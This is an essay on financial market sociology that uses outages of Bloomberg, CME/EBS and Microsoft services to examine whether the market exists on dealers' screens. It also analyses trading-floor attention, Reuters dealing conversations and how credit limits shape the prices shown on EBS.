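By 2015, Bloomberg terminals combined bond prices, news, chat and a trading platform. On Friday 17 April that year, they failed around the world. The outage began at about 8.30 in London, when Asian trading was closing and European trading was opening, according to *Bloomberg's global outage paralyses investors*, a Financial Times article reprinted by Euro2day. Most terminals worked again by 10.45, though some users' screens were dark for six hours. Bloomberg blamed hardware and software faults that had "overwhelmed" its network. Its several back-up systems did not prevent the failure.

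When Bloomberg's terminals failed, many firms had another screen to use. CTV News' *Bloomberg says internal network issue likely caused terminal outage* quotes a London analyst who thought most trading firms also kept Reuters terminals, partly in case of an outage. This would have helped currency dealers more than bond dealers, because Bloomberg was far ahead of Reuters in bonds. Its platform carried 37 per cent of electronic government bond trading in Europe and about 70 per cent of trading in the safer corporate bonds.

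Bloomberg and its rivals were already arguing over whether Bloomberg's screens were a market or only displayed one. The rivals complained that Bloomberg escaped the rules for trading venues, such as the duty to watch for abuse. Bloomberg answered that it didn't match bids with offers but only published them and let buyers and sellers communicate.

The UK Debt Management Office, which borrows for the government, was due to sell £3 billion of Treasury bills that morning, which are loans the government repays within months. In its *Postponement Of UK Treasury Bill Tender* (2015), the office blamed its "third party platform supplier", postponed the sale and cancelled all the bids it had received. It rescheduled the sale for the afternoon.

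The Bloomberg outage reduced trading in government bond futures on the German exchange Eurex, which has its own systems and hadn't failed. Euro2day reports that volume in those futures fell by about a third from normal levels. Much of the drop may have occurred because bond dealers use futures to reduce their risk, so they needed fewer futures when they traded fewer bonds. But some traders may also have held back because they were missing the news, chat and bond prices that they usually watch alongside futures. Roush (2015), in *Bloomberg terminals hit by outage on Friday morning*, cites a London trader who said the failure had made trading harder and added to a nervous mood.

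The terminals failed again on 21 May 2025. Capital Brief's *Bloomberg outage hits London traders, disrupts bond auctions* reports that service came back after around 90 minutes, while Financial News' *Bloomberg Terminal outage hits financial markets data* reports almost three hours of disruption. Users lost live prices and chat. "You can't load anything new, you can't update spreadsheets," a strategist at the bank RBC said in NDTV's *Bloomberg terminal outage disrupts bond sales across Europe*.

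Bond dealers had better alternatives this time. A trader quoted in The DESK's *Bloomberg Terminal outage* (2025) thought banks had still managed to stream prices on MarketAxess and Tradeweb, two competing platforms. Clients connected to either could keep trading with the same dealers.

Governments had less choice. The UK kept bidding for a bond maturing in 2031 open until 11.30 instead of 10, and the European Union gave bidders in its sale an extra hour. Reuters' *Bloomberg terminal back up after outage affects European bond sales* (2025) adds that Portugal and Sweden also delayed auctions. The Swedish debt office takes its bids through Bloomberg's auction system, so bidders cannot submit bids when that system is down.

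The strong claim fits these auctions best. A bid is an entry in a computer system, and in 2015 the British office could cancel a morning's bids with one announcement. But the investors still wanted the debt, so their demand did not come from the system that collected it. Bloomberg Law's *Europe Debt Sales Proceed With Delays After Bloomberg Outage* (2025) reports that that year's British and EU sales both ended with solid demand once bidders could get through.

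### When EBS and Chicago futures stopped together

The failure on Friday 28 November 2025 was more revealing because it removed prices that currency dealers everywhere use. CME Group runs the futures exchange in Chicago and owns EBS and BrokerTec. At 2.40 in the morning London time, a cooling failure at a data centre outside Chicago halted all of CME's markets. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, report that temperatures inside passed 38°C on a freezing night. CME didn't switch to its back-up site near New York because it had information that the problem would be brief.

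EBS reopened at noon in London after more than nine hours, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*. BrokerTec's order books for European bonds and the most traded Treasuries were also back while futures were still halted, according to The TRADE's *UPDATED*. Futures took roughly eleven hours to return, and Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025) reports that they were trading again by 13.35.

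Some traders didn't realise at first what had happened. An oil trader in Singapore took CME's warning for a hoax because prices were still streaming in. A few minutes later the screen froze. A trader in London suspected his Wi-Fi. Someone who blames his Wi-Fi for a frozen price assumes that the market is still moving and he can no longer see it. This is the ordinary view of a screen as a window, but here it was wrong because trading on CME had stopped.

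EBS and the Chicago futures are two of the three places from which most of the currency market takes its reference prices, and they went down at the same time. Other currency platforms stayed open and most firms kept quoting, but at much worse prices. The Swiss National Bank later studied the outage, and *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB* reports that the euro-dollar spread widened eightfold, and almost thirtyfold for trading firms that are not banks.

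A normal spread is 0.0001 dollars, about what *Bid-Ask Spreads on Currencies Narrow as EBS Trade Resumes* (Fleetham, 2025) shows after EBS reopened. At that spread, someone who buys €10 million and immediately sells them loses $1,000. The loss is $8,000 if the spread is eight times as wide, and $30,000 if it is thirty times as wide.

Other estimates differ a good deal. *CME outage sparks FX soul search* reports that spreads grew to between two and four times their normal width in currencies with active futures, but by up to 124 times at some non-bank firms. In all the estimates, non-banks had the most trouble. According to FX Markets' *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*, at least one non-bank stopped quoting altogether.

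Dealers who can't see a current price have good reason to quote a wide spread. Suppose a dealer last saw the euro at 1.1569 bid and 1.1570 ask, and keeps quoting those prices after the euro has risen to 1.1579. If a better-informed caller buys €10 million at 1.1570, the dealer loses $9,000. The dealer can avoid this by bidding well below the last known price and asking well above it, or by not answering at all.

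But dealers had also lost places to trade. A firm that buys euros from a client normally sells them within seconds on EBS, or sells futures against them. During the outage, it had to hold the position for longer and would charge for the risk. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* reports that financial institutions with their own servers in the building also had to take them offline, and that banks turned away business.

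These causes can't be completely separated because they all began at the same minute. But currency futures account for only about 2 per cent of trading in spot currencies and outright forwards, which are exchanges of currency at a later date, and this suggests that missing prices mattered a lot. If dealers had lost only somewhere to trade 2 per cent of the volume, spreads elsewhere would hardly have multiplied. EBS is larger, so its lost trading capacity could still explain part of the effect. The Full FX's *The Last Look…*, a column on the currency market, calls the outage a problem of data rather than liquidity. It adds that a firm that can't keep pricing when a main venue fails is a "recycler", passing on other people's prices. The columnist thought that only a couple of newer non-bank firms had quoted wider spreads, which is hard to reconcile with the Swiss figures.

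Bond dealers noticed the outage too. A fund manager who had to trade Treasuries that day found the market "noticeably thinner and wider", meaning dealers offered smaller amounts at larger spreads. But he pointed out that it was the end of the month and the day after Thanksgiving, when trading is thin anyway. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025) describes brokers as "flying blind" and reluctant to trade without live prices, but says the quiet day limited the damage.

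When the prices came back, some market makers still held off until they could be sure that CME had fixed the problem and that they could rely on what the screen showed. In April 2014, when an earlier CME failure stopped electronic trading in some farm products, traders went back to the exchange floor, where they could see and hear one another. Currency dealers don't have that option because their market has never had a floor.

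### Two days without e-mail

In November 2026 dealers lost different tools when Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot failed. The outage was in its second day on Friday 13 November. 凤凰网's *微软服务宕机，金融圈退回了“传真机时代”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting whose title refers to a return to "the age of the fax machine", describes traders in Singapore making phone calls and desks in Japan sending faxes. A task that normally took a one-second e-mail could now take a call of several minutes.

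Trading went on almost as usual. Markets were calm overall, and a bond strategist in Tokyo said the outage hardly affected deals. The backlog was in confirmations, the messages in which two firms check that they have recorded the same deal. The head of execution sales for Australia and New Zealand at the Swiss bank UBS says in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026) that she moved to other channels and added checks of trade summaries. But some banks in Singapore couldn't complete financing deals, and a young trader in Hong Kong told Butcher, in *Without emails, junior traders had a horrible experience of forgotten processes*, that complicated trades were on hold because nobody wanted to fax the settlement terms.

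The same trader had to check the expiry dates of options two or three times on faxed confirmations. Older dealers remember such work as routine. Kevin Rodgers, a former head of currency trading at Deutsche Bank, told Butcher that clients used to fax in their orders, which was a bad idea because traders could fill them at prices that suited themselves. Typing errors in a fax could also lead to the wrong trade.

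Spreads multiplied during the CME failure of 2025, when dealers could talk to anyone they liked but were missing important prices. In the 2026 e-mail outage they still had their prices, and the main result was that paperwork piled up. The comparison isn't clean, because e-mail was never the main way dealers talked to one another. Butcher, in *Bankers struck by Outlook outage*, notes that people in sales and trading could still use Bloomberg chat. A London broker quoted by 凤凰网 also expected institutions to trade less if the automatic processing of deals stayed down. If the outage had lasted a week, it might have affected prices as well.

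### How much of the market was left?

Knorr Cetina concedes that dealers may turn to the telephone when the electronics fail. A deal agreed by telephone during an outage binds both banks and leaves each with the same position as a deal on EBS would. If dealers can make such deals while their screens are down, the market can't exist only on the screen.

The outages don't show that dealers could manage without screens, because each one left some screens working. Dealers still had Reuters terminals in 2015, Tradeweb and MarketAxess in May 2025, and the remaining currency platforms that November. Switching from a failed Bloomberg terminal to Tradeweb shows only that no single company's screen is the market. We also can't infer from the early 1970s what a total failure would look like now. Banks then had clerks, telex lines and a morning routine for collecting prices, and the market was a small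 fraction of its present size.

The outages also weaken the idea that screens only display a market that exists independently of them. When EBS and the futures stopped, dealers on platforms that still worked quoted far worse prices, at least partly because they had lost the prices they normally watched. Many of these quotes came from software, so the watching was often done by a program reading a data feed. The narrow spreads that clients normally see seem to depend on dealers having a common price to watch, including dealers who do little of their trading where that price comes from.

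How much a dealer depends on the screen varies from firm to firm. A large bank that matches most of its customers' trades internally can see what they are buying and selling, and can use that to work out a reasonable price for a while without the screen. A small trading firm that bases its quotes on EBS and Chicago futures prices has little else to go on, so for that firm the claim that the market is on the screen is nearly true.

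## How do dealers watch their screens and listen to one another?

Even when all their screens are working, dealers also learn from colleagues within earshot who trade other currencies and from friends at other banks, with whom they exchange typed messages. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger treat the screen as the dealer's main object of attention and the room as secondary. One of the three typed conversations they print from Monday, 25 November 1996, suggests that the room mattered more than they imply.

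### Eyes on the market, ears on the room

Currency dealers sit close enough to see and hear one another, which is all Goffman required for a social situation. But they look at monitors and often have their backs to their colleagues. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call this a "face-to-screen situation", in contrast to the face-to-face encounters Goffman studied.

Researchers argue that dealers watch their screens while listening to the room. A dealer switches on the screens in the morning and from then on hardly looks away, even while talking or shouting to somebody. Around the dealer, people shout questions, talk to one another and let out what Goffman called "response cries", which are exclamations, such as a groan or "oops", that people don't address to anyone in particular. If the dealer in German marks groans, the dealer in Swiss francs can tell that something has happened to the mark without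 either of them looking up.

Dividing attention this way is practical because people can look in only one direction at a time but hear from all sides. A dealer who overhears an answer can keep watching the screen instead of turning round to ask and perhaps missing a request for a price.

Dealers also followed the market by ear, because the voice broker called out prices over the intercom and clients telephoned. They followed some of their colleagues by eye, through an on-screen window that showed each incoming request to everyone trading the same currency and, once the bank had them, through bulletin boards. The heads of trading, who spent most of their time at dealing desks, watched the market too, but they also watched their dealers for signs of whether they were paying attention.

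### Getting ready for the next call

According to Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, dealers watch their screens intensely all day, even though the current price is always displayed, because they need to be prepared. A spot dealer decides on a price in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to look anything up. Dealers need the relevant information "ready to hand" before a caller appears, so they try to stay in a state Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call "preinformation".

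Suppose a dealer comes back from a ten-minute break and a caller immediately asks for a price in $20 million. The broker shows 1.4062 and 1.4067. A dealer who had kept watching would know whether the dollar had just jumped there after one large purchase or had hardly moved in those ten minutes. The returning dealer could find out from a chart, but reading it takes longer than a caller will wait.

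In Zurich this preparation began before the first deal. Dealers caught up with the previous time zone, then attended a morning meeting where analysts on the floor and in London presented their forecasts. During the day dealers kept some conversations open on screen and added a line or two between deals. Conversations held only to exchange information were most common around the opening and the close and when trading was slow.

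Dealers also prepare for scheduled announcements. Governments and central banks give the day and hour at which they will publish interest rate decisions or figures on unemployment, prices or consumer confidence, so dealers across the market can anticipate them together. How much a figure matters depends on what dealers expected. If they expect 150,000 new American jobs and the figure is 150,000, the dollar may move little, because they have already allowed for it. If the figure is 250,000, those who sold dollars beforehand have to decide within seconds whether to buy them back.

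Analysts and dealers fit each figure into a story about where a currency is heading. The story might be that the American economy is weak and interest rates will soon fall. The next release gives them a reason to keep the story or change it, and new versions spread through typed conversations, on-screen commentary and televised discussions. Mergers, natural disasters and political crises also change the story, but they don't happen at a scheduled time that people can prepare for.

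The calendar works only because people outside the market cooperate. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger point out that central banks and statistical offices have to publish at regular intervals, prevent leaks and give everyone access at the same time. If a statistical office told a few banks first, dealers at the others would again depend on pipes, meaning personal contacts, for their information.

The two authors also suggest that these releases make dealers feel that they belong together. They take the idea from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought a group develops solidarity when its members become excited at the same time. But they call this a plausible assumption and offer no interviews to support it. An unexpected jobs figure that makes money for dealers who own dollars loses money for those who owe them. Both groups are excited at 1.30 in the afternoon, but it is hard to see why that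 should make them feel solidarity with one another. The calendar's effect on attention is much easier to believe, since a dealer with money at stake has good reason to be at the desk when the figure comes out.

Option dealers have to anticipate further ahead than spot dealers. A spot dealer can close a position by the evening, but an option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell a currency at a fixed price, may run for months. When option dealers hand their book to colleagues in the next time zone, they explain by telephone or on screen what they are trying to do with it. Suppose a Zurich dealer has sold a client the right to buy $10 million in January at 1.42 francs. If the dollar is then at 1.43, the bank loses 100,000 francs, less whatever the client paid for the option. The dealer may ask a colleague in New York to watch the price overnight and buy some dollars if it passes 1.41.

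Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe this handover as an attempt to intertwine the consciousness of people in different time zones. That description seems grand, since clear instructions would achieve much the same. But the handover doesn't end the Zurich dealer's watching. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger observe that the dealer can still see the book on screen in the evening, and that it stays on the dealer's mind while somebody else manages it.

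### Ten million dollars in twenty seconds

At 9.23 Greenwich Mean Time on 25 November 1996, a dealer in London asked the Zurich bank for a price. Their conversation was the shortest and most common kind, lasting twenty seconds or less. Like all such conversations, it was in English.

The first two lines contained only identifying details. They showed that the request came from the London spot desk of another large bank, which ran its worldwide spot trading from New York. They also gave the date and time, a reference number and the name of the dealer at the Zurich terminal. The Zurich dealer could therefore see which bank was calling before he knew how much it wanted to trade.

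In the third line the caller typed "CHF 10 PLS". CHF is the code for Swiss francs, and 10 means 10 million dollars. He didn't mention dollars because a price for francs meant a price against the dollar unless somebody said otherwise. He gave no greeting and didn't indicate whether he wanted to buy or sell.

The Zurich dealer answered "6267", which combined the last two digits of two prices. He would buy dollars at 1.4062 francs and sell them at 1.4067. He could leave out the 1.40 because both men already knew it.

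The caller typed "67", which meant he was buying $10 million at 1.4067. The deal was now done, and he owed 14,067,000 francs. He could also have typed "buy" or "mine". Typing "62" would have meant he was selling $10 million at 1.4062 instead.

The remaining lines were a closing routine stored in the system. They confirmed the amount, gave 27 November as the day the money would move, named the account where the London bank should send the francs, and ended with "thanks and bye".

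The spread on the $10 million was 0.0005 × 10,000,000 = 5,000 francs. The Zurich dealer would earn it only if he could buy the dollars back at 1.4062. If the dollar rose first and he had to pay 1.4075, he would lose 8,000 francs.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger divide such a conversation into three steps, which they call challenge, engagement and repositioning. The request is a challenge because the dealer has to quote a buying and a selling price to someone who may know more than he does. Quoting engages him because he must then trade at either price if the caller wants to. Afterwards both have a different position in the market.

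They add that the message "6267" sets the exchange rate "globally" for that moment. This overstates the effect of an ordinary deal made in a conversation that only the two desks could read.

### Why the caller does not say that he is buying

The caller had probably decided to buy before he typed anything. If he had said so, the Zurich dealer could have quoted 1.4064 and 1.4069 instead, and the caller would have paid 2,000 francs more for the same dollars. The dealers' rules therefore required the caller to ask a neutral question and the dealer to answer with both a buying and a selling price.

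The two rules work together like having one child cut a cake and another choose a piece. A dealer who raises both prices because he expects a buyer takes a risk. If the caller turns out to be a seller, the dealer has to pay 1.4064 for dollars he could have had for 1.4062. As long as the dealer can't tell which side the caller is on, his safest quote is close to the price at which he would willingly buy or sell. Haggling would undermine this, because a caller who objected to one price would reveal which one he cared about. A caller who disliked the quote could only end the conversation and try later or elsewhere, and doing this too often damaged the relationship.

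The dealer could, however, get some clues from the identification lines. If the caller worked for a large hedge fund or an important investment bank, the dealer might treat the request as a warning, since such a caller could be about to trade much more than he asked for. A caller who wanted $50 million might ask five banks for $10 million each at the same time. He would wait for all five prices before buying, because the first bank to learn that he was buying might buy dollars too and push up the price.

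This was hard on conscientious dealers. Under an informal code of honour, they were supposed to answer almost at once, keep the spread narrow and quote even when they stood to lose. But the bank that answered first in this example would wait the longest for a reply, and would be committed to its price the whole time.

That commitment lasted about two seconds. While a quote stands, the caller can profit if the market moves. If the dollar jumps and other dealers start bidding 1.4075, a caller who can still buy $10 million from Zurich at 1.4067 makes 8,000 francs without any risk. Giving callers a minute to answer would encourage them to do this repeatedly, while a tenth of a second would be too short for them to read the price and type a reply.

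Within the two seconds, the dealer had to honour even a price he had typed by mistake, unless he pressed an interrupt key before the caller accepted. The Reuters system let only one dealer write at a time, and this key took the turn back from the other side and cancelled the quote.

Two hours after the London deal, a caller in Milan broke the time limit. He asked the Zurich dealer, whom colleagues regarded as the king of the floor, for a price on $5 million. The dealer quoted "6364", a spread of one ten-thousandth of a franc, or 500 francs on the whole amount. The caller didn't reply. Both men pressed their interrupt keys, and then the dealer typed "HALLOOOOOO" and told the caller that this was spot, not forwards, where people can take their time.

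The caller apologised and blamed a customer who was still deciding. A little later he typed "my risk", which released the Zurich dealer from the old price. When the customer was ready, the caller asked again, got the quote "6263", and sold. He received 1.4062 francs per dollar instead of the 1.4063 first quoted, so the delay cost 500 francs.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger use the Milan exchange to show how dealers enforce their rules without going to court. Legal sanctions were almost entirely unavailable in this market, and dealers would have found them inefficient anyway. They reprimanded one another during the conversation and, in serious cases, stopped dealing with someone, as did the option dealer who complained about reciprocity. The exchange clearly shows a dealer enforcing a rule, but the researchers can't say how often such reprimands occurred or how often dealers let a slow reply pass.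 They sorted their transcripts into types and put conversations like this one in a separate category.

### A warning to a friend in London

At 13.01 the same day, the Zurich dealer who traded dollars against francs was in touch with a dealer at the London office of a large American bank. They were friends, and their conversation broke nearly every convention the London buyer had followed that morning.

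The Zurich dealer began by sharing information. He wrote that the market would "test back lower rates now", meaning that he expected the dollar to fall. His friend then asked whether he could "give" him $15 million, which revealed that the friend was selling. The Zurich dealer wrote "sure" and quoted a single price, 83, presumably for 1.4083 francs, rather than the usual two. His friend sent a thank-you full of typing errors, the Zurich dealer wrote "welcome", and neither used the usual closing routine at that point.

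The Zurich dealer bought $15 million just after predicting that the dollar would fall, which is odd if he only wanted to make money on this deal. If the dollar fell to 1.4073 before he could sell, he would lose 15,000 francs. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger were told that keeping the friendship mattered more to him than the profit. This interpretation is plausible, but the conversation doesn't show what else he had on his books. If he already owed dollars, or had a client waiting to buy some, he may have been happy to take them.

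After the deal he wrote to his friend that the Zurich floor was buying around 150 million German marks against francs, but that the price looked "damn toppish", meaning that he didn't expect the mark to rise much further. He also named another Swiss bank that he thought was selling. A dealer who saw only the price on screen might take the rise for the start of a trend and buy, but the friend knew that one large order was behind it and could expect the rise to stop when the order was complete.

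This is one of the gifts of information that Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe. The Zurich dealer asked for nothing in exchange, but he immediately learned that an important American bank was selling dollars. For that reason, a dealer may want to trade with well-informed friends even at a poor price. These friendships could begin on screen, and dealers often met in person only after typing to each other for some time.

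Dealers could make a deal and give information as a gift in the same conversation, but they offered the information at the beginning or the end, never between a quote and the reply. This may be partly because a caller has only two seconds to answer a quote. A comment on where the dollar is going could also sound like an attempt to influence the answer.

The news about German marks is the best evidence in these transcripts that the trading room matters. The man who passed it on traded only dollars against francs, so he must have learned of the order for marks from colleagues, either by hearing them or through the bank's internal systems. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe part of what he gave his friend as local knowledge from the Zurich trading room. His on-screen message brought that knowledge to a dealer in London, who could now tell the people sitting next to him. If the marks were for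 a client, a rival bank had also learned about that client's order.

To quote $10 million to a stranger, a dealer probably needed only the screen and a morning spent watching the market. But dealers had to hear from people near the order that somebody was halfway through buying 150 million marks, because neither the electronic broker nor the news services showed it. That information was more valuable to a dealer than most of what every bank could see.

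### Speaking so that colleagues can overhear

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger mainly wanted to know how screens connect dealers who are far apart, so they give few examples of what dealers on one floor say to each other. In *Unpacking collaboration* (1995), Heath, Jirotka and colleagues studied how share dealers at a securities house in the City of London combined their own work with that of the people around them. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger knew of no other published study of financial markets in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that examines in detail how people make what they are doing clear to one another.

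The study is one of a larger group that *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) calls "workplace studies". Researchers who do these studies spend long periods in control rooms, newsrooms, hospitals and offices, and some also film people at work and analyse short pieces of the recording. Film is useful because the actions they look for are small and quick. If an interviewer asks a dealer how he knew that a colleague was in trouble, he may not remember that he glanced up at a particular word.

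The clearest example in the review is the control rooms of the London Underground. Each line has a controller, who looks after the whole service, and assistants who handle signals and passenger information. They have large displays of the trains, cameras on the platforms, telephones and a radio link to the drivers. If someone finds a suspicious package, the staff may have to clear the station, empty trains, close part of the line and reschedule trains and crews. Each of them is busy with a separate task and has no time to brief the others.

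The controllers solve this by speaking so that colleagues can overhear. When a controller asks a driver to do something over the radio, he pronounces certain words or sentences so that people nearby can pick out what concerns them. When he changes the timetable, he talks it through aloud, although he isn't addressing anyone. The person responsible for passenger information can then start on an announcement without asking what is going on. According to Heath and colleagues, the staff can make sense of the displays only because they follow one another's work in this way.

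If dealers do the same, some of what looks like a response cry on a trading floor may be meant for other people. A dealer who swears loudly at a falling price tells the whole desk about it without turning round. Like the controllers, dealers have busy eyes, tasks that affect one another and no time for briefings.

However, dealers have less reason to share everything than people in a control room, who all want the trains to run, because each dealer has his own profit target and bonus. If he announces that he is about to sell $50 million, a colleague may sell first. The Zurich bank did credit each day's profits and losses to the dealer's desk as well as to the dealer, which gave people at the same desk some reason to help one another. It is hard to judge from interviews how much dealers kept to themselves, because they are unlikely to volunteer it.

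The review also describes research at a medium-sized airport by Lucy Suchman, Charles Goodwin, Marjorie Goodwin and others. Staff in different places watched planes arrive and leave on closed-circuit television. People with different jobs drew different but compatible conclusions from the same picture. A baggage handler and somebody responsible for passengers, for instance, might look at the same plane for different reasons. The Goodwins concluded that the airline had many partial views, which its staff managed to fit together, but no "master overview".

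This complicates the idea that a scope gives all dealers the same view of the market. They may see the same numbers, but a fall in the dollar helps a dealer who owes dollars and hurts one who owns them. An option dealer who thinks in months may not care. The comparison has limits, since two spot dealers in dollars against francs have much more in common than a baggage handler and a gate agent. Still, it suggests that a shared display explains why dealers notice the same event at the same time better than it explains how they interpret it.

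### Do dealers react before they think?

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger believe that dealers follow the market with their bodies as well as their minds. They describe dealers sitting with face and chest towards the screens, close enough to "tremble and shake" when the market does. They compare this to what Mead called a conversation of gestures, in which each side responds to the other's movement almost by reflex. In a dog fight, Mead's example, one dog shifts its weight and the other immediately changes its stance.

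Their main evidence is how dealers talked about losses. In Zurich, a dealer who had lost money might say that he "got hammered", "got blown up" or "got killed". Many of the other expressions were sexual, and one dealer summed up the vocabulary as "sex and violence". Even the bank's deal forms used the word "aggressor" for the caller. Goffman thought that physical presence makes people vulnerable to attack, and the two authors argue that dealers feel similarly exposed to people hundreds of miles away.

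Language like this shows that losses hurt and that dealers thought of deals as a kind of fight. But it is poor evidence about reflexes, because dealers choose these words after the event, and new recruits learn them from older colleagues, as they would in the army or on a football team.

Two teams have measured traders' physical responses while they worked. Lo and Repin (2002), in *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing*, studied ten professional traders during live trading. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, as well as blood volume pulse and other signs of arousal. They also recorded market prices to identify market events. The traders' skin responses were significantly correlated with brief market events, and changes in their heart and circulation with how much prices fluctuated.

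Skin conductance is better evidence than vocabulary, because traders can't easily fake the sweat on their fingers. It supports the claim that they respond physically to the market and not only to people in the room. But it doesn't show that they respond before they deliberate. Skin conductance usually starts to rise one to three seconds after its cause, and by then a spot dealer may already have read a quote and answered it. A trader who saw the price fall, worked out that he had lost 20,000 francs and only then began to sweat would produce the same correlation. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know when each trader made up his mind, and even then a sample of ten would be small.

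In a larger study, *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing* (2022), Singh, Xu and colleagues measured 55 traders at a big financial institution during normal working hours for five days. They combined heart rate, pulse and skin measurements into a single score for excitement, stress and irritation. They compared these physical measurements with the traders' own transactions and with market movements, found statistically significant relations, and interviewed the traders afterwards about what had affected them. They conclude that this kind of activation plays a prominent role in how professionals deal with financial risk. The study makes it much less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to the ten people measured. But it doesn't settle whether traders trade because they are excited or become excited because they have just made a large trade.

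The speed of spot dealing is a better reason to doubt that dealers deliberate over each quote. The Zurich dealer who typed "6267" had little time to think about where the dollar was going. He could answer quickly because he had been thinking about it all morning and already knew roughly where he wanted to buy and sell, so the speed of his answer doesn't show that it was a reflex.

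## What does an order screen show, and what does it leave out?

The Zurich dealer could answer "6267" so quickly partly because an electronic broker's software had collected the waiting orders, added some of them together and left most off his screen. A dealer who knows the software's rules can guess at what is missing, but may still be surprised.

### Eight million dollars at 1.4062

In the 1990s a broker such as EBS showed dealers only the highest bid and the lowest ask, and hid orders at worse prices. When several dealers bid the same price, the screen showed the total amount they wanted to buy, but not their names or how many of them there were. If someone then sold less than that total, the software filled the earliest bid first.

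Suppose one dealer bids for $5 million at 1.4062 francs, another then bids for $3 million at the same price, and a third bids for $10 million at 1.4055. The screen shows everyone a bid of 1.4062 for $8 million. A sale of $6 million would fill the whole $5 million order and a third of the $3 million order.

A sale of $8 million uses up both. The best bid drops by 0.0007 francs to 1.4055. Dealers could not have seen this gap beforehand, because the screen would have looked the same with another $10 million waiting at 1.4061. Someone who owned $18 million and hoped to sell it all at 1.4062 would get 7,000 francs less than expected for the last $10 million. Other dealers might take the drop for a reaction to news.

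A price for a larger amount gives some warning of such gaps. *Credit management for electronic brokerage system*, a patent for this kind of broker, provides for such a price, combining several banks' orders if necessary. According to CME Group's *User Help System*, dealers using today's EBS screen can choose an amount and see how far from the best price they would have to go to trade it. With the amount set to $10 million, the screen in this example would show 1.4055 beside 1.4062.

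Even the full order book would contain only the orders dealers had chosen to enter. A dealer with $50 million to sell may enter $5 million at a time to avoid pushing the price down, and someone else may enter a large bid only to mislead.

Layout also affects how dealers read a price. They pay attention to the last two digits and take the rest, the "big figure", for granted. When the dollar rises from 1.4098 to 1.4103, those two digits go from 98 to 03, as if the price had fallen. A dealer who gets the big figure wrong by one on a $10 million trade makes an error of 100,000 francs. Only a couple of weeks after EBS started running, its developers added a warning for when the big figure changes, according to WatersTechnology's *EBS Upgrades User Interface To Solve 'Big Figure' Problem*.

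The page of indicative prices showed a dealer roughly where the dollar stood but, unlike the broker's firm prices, not whether it had become expensive to trade. Goodhart, Ito and Payne (1996), in *One Day in June, 1994*, compared indicative prices with firm ones on Reuters 2000-2, the main rival of EBS. The midpoint between bid and ask was similar in both. But the spread between firm prices varied through the day and depended on how often dealers traded, while indicative spreads clustered at round numbers.

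### Why two dealers can see different best prices

Either bank in a spot deal could fail in the two business days before the money moves. Banks therefore limit how much they are willing to have at stake with each other, and the broker's software applies these limits before it shows anyone a price. *Quasi-Centralized Limit Order Books* (2015) sets out the rule. Every bank gives the platform a limit for every other bank, which can be anything from zero to infinity. The quantity of one bank's order that another bank sees is then

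visible quantity = min(size of the order, limit the first bank sets for the second, limit the second sets for the first)

In the example above, suppose bank A placed the bid for $5 million at 1.4062, bank B the bid for $3 million at the same price, and bank C the bid for $10 million at 1.4055. Dealers at three other banks could see the following:

| Credit the dealer's bank shares with A, B and C | Best bid on screen | Quantity on screen |
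|---|---|---|
| Ample with all three | 1.4062 | $8 million |
| $2 million with A, ample with B and C | 1.4062 | $5 million |
| None with A or B, ample with C | 1.4055 | $10 million |

On a sale of $5 million, the bank in the last row receives 3,500 francs less than the bank in the first row. In practice smaller banks suffered most from this, because the large banks gave them little credit.

*Combined order limit for a group of related transactions*, another patent, explains that EBS used the filter to check credit before displaying prices, so that the prices on a dealer's screen were "dealable". Otherwise a dealer might try to sell at 1.4062, be refused for lack of credit, and find that the price had since moved. But banks set their limits privately, as *Counterparty Credit Limits* (2017) notes. A dealer who saw the best bid suddenly worsen might therefore not know whether buyers had withdrawn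 or the dealer's bank had used up its credit with them.

Knorr Cetina writes that dealers' screens are "identically replicated in all institutions and on all trading floors". This is true of the equipment and layout, but the prices shown can differ because of credit limits. They probably differed little between banks of the rank she studied, which could expect generous limits from one another.

Today's EBS screen deals with this by showing two kinds of price. The best price in the whole market, regardless of credit, appears in red at the top, and CME Group describes it as "for display purposes only". The prices at which the dealer's own bank can trade appear below it. All dealers can see the red price, but some can't trade at it. A scopic system is supposed to combine seeing the market with acting on it, but a dealer using this screen may have to look at one price to see the market and another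 to trade.

### What a bond dealer sees of a client

Bond dealers who answer requests for quotes know who wants to trade but can't see their rivals' prices. The procedure is older than the screen, and *eCommerce in the Fixed Income Markets* (2005), from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, describes how investors used to telephone several dealers and trade with whichever offered the best price. A dealer could only guess how many others the client was calling.

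A request on screen usually shows whether the client wants to buy or sell, and often how many dealers the client has asked, though not which ones. A dealer with five rivals has to quote a price that is better for the client, and less profitable, than a dealer with one. But when many dealers compete to sell a bond, the winner is likely to be the one who most underestimated its value, so a dealer may also be wary of winning.

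The pension fund that bought €20 million of a German government bond paid 99.50, while the other two dealers asked 99.52 and 99.53. The winning dealer typically sees the second-best price, which dealers call the "cover". Here it is 99.52, so the winner could have asked 99.51, still made the sale, and earned €2,000 more. The dealer who asked 99.52 learns that this price came second, while the one who asked 99.53 learns only that the fund traded with somebody else. Neither sees the winning price on the request screen, and dealers the fund did not ask see nothing.

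The software is closer to Knorr Cetina's pipes than to a scope, because it runs a small private auction among people the client has picked, and each of them learns a different part of the result.

### What happened when EBS added a decimal place

Listing what a screen hides is easier than showing that dealers would behave differently if its rules changed. In March 2011 EBS changed one such rule by adding a fifth decimal to the price of a euro in dollars. Until then the price had moved in steps of 0.0001, which dealers call a pip, so anyone who wanted to outbid 1.3994 had to offer at least 1.3995. After the change, 1.39941 was enough. In September 2012 EBS partly reversed the change for most currency pairs by allowing only 0 or 5 as the last digit.

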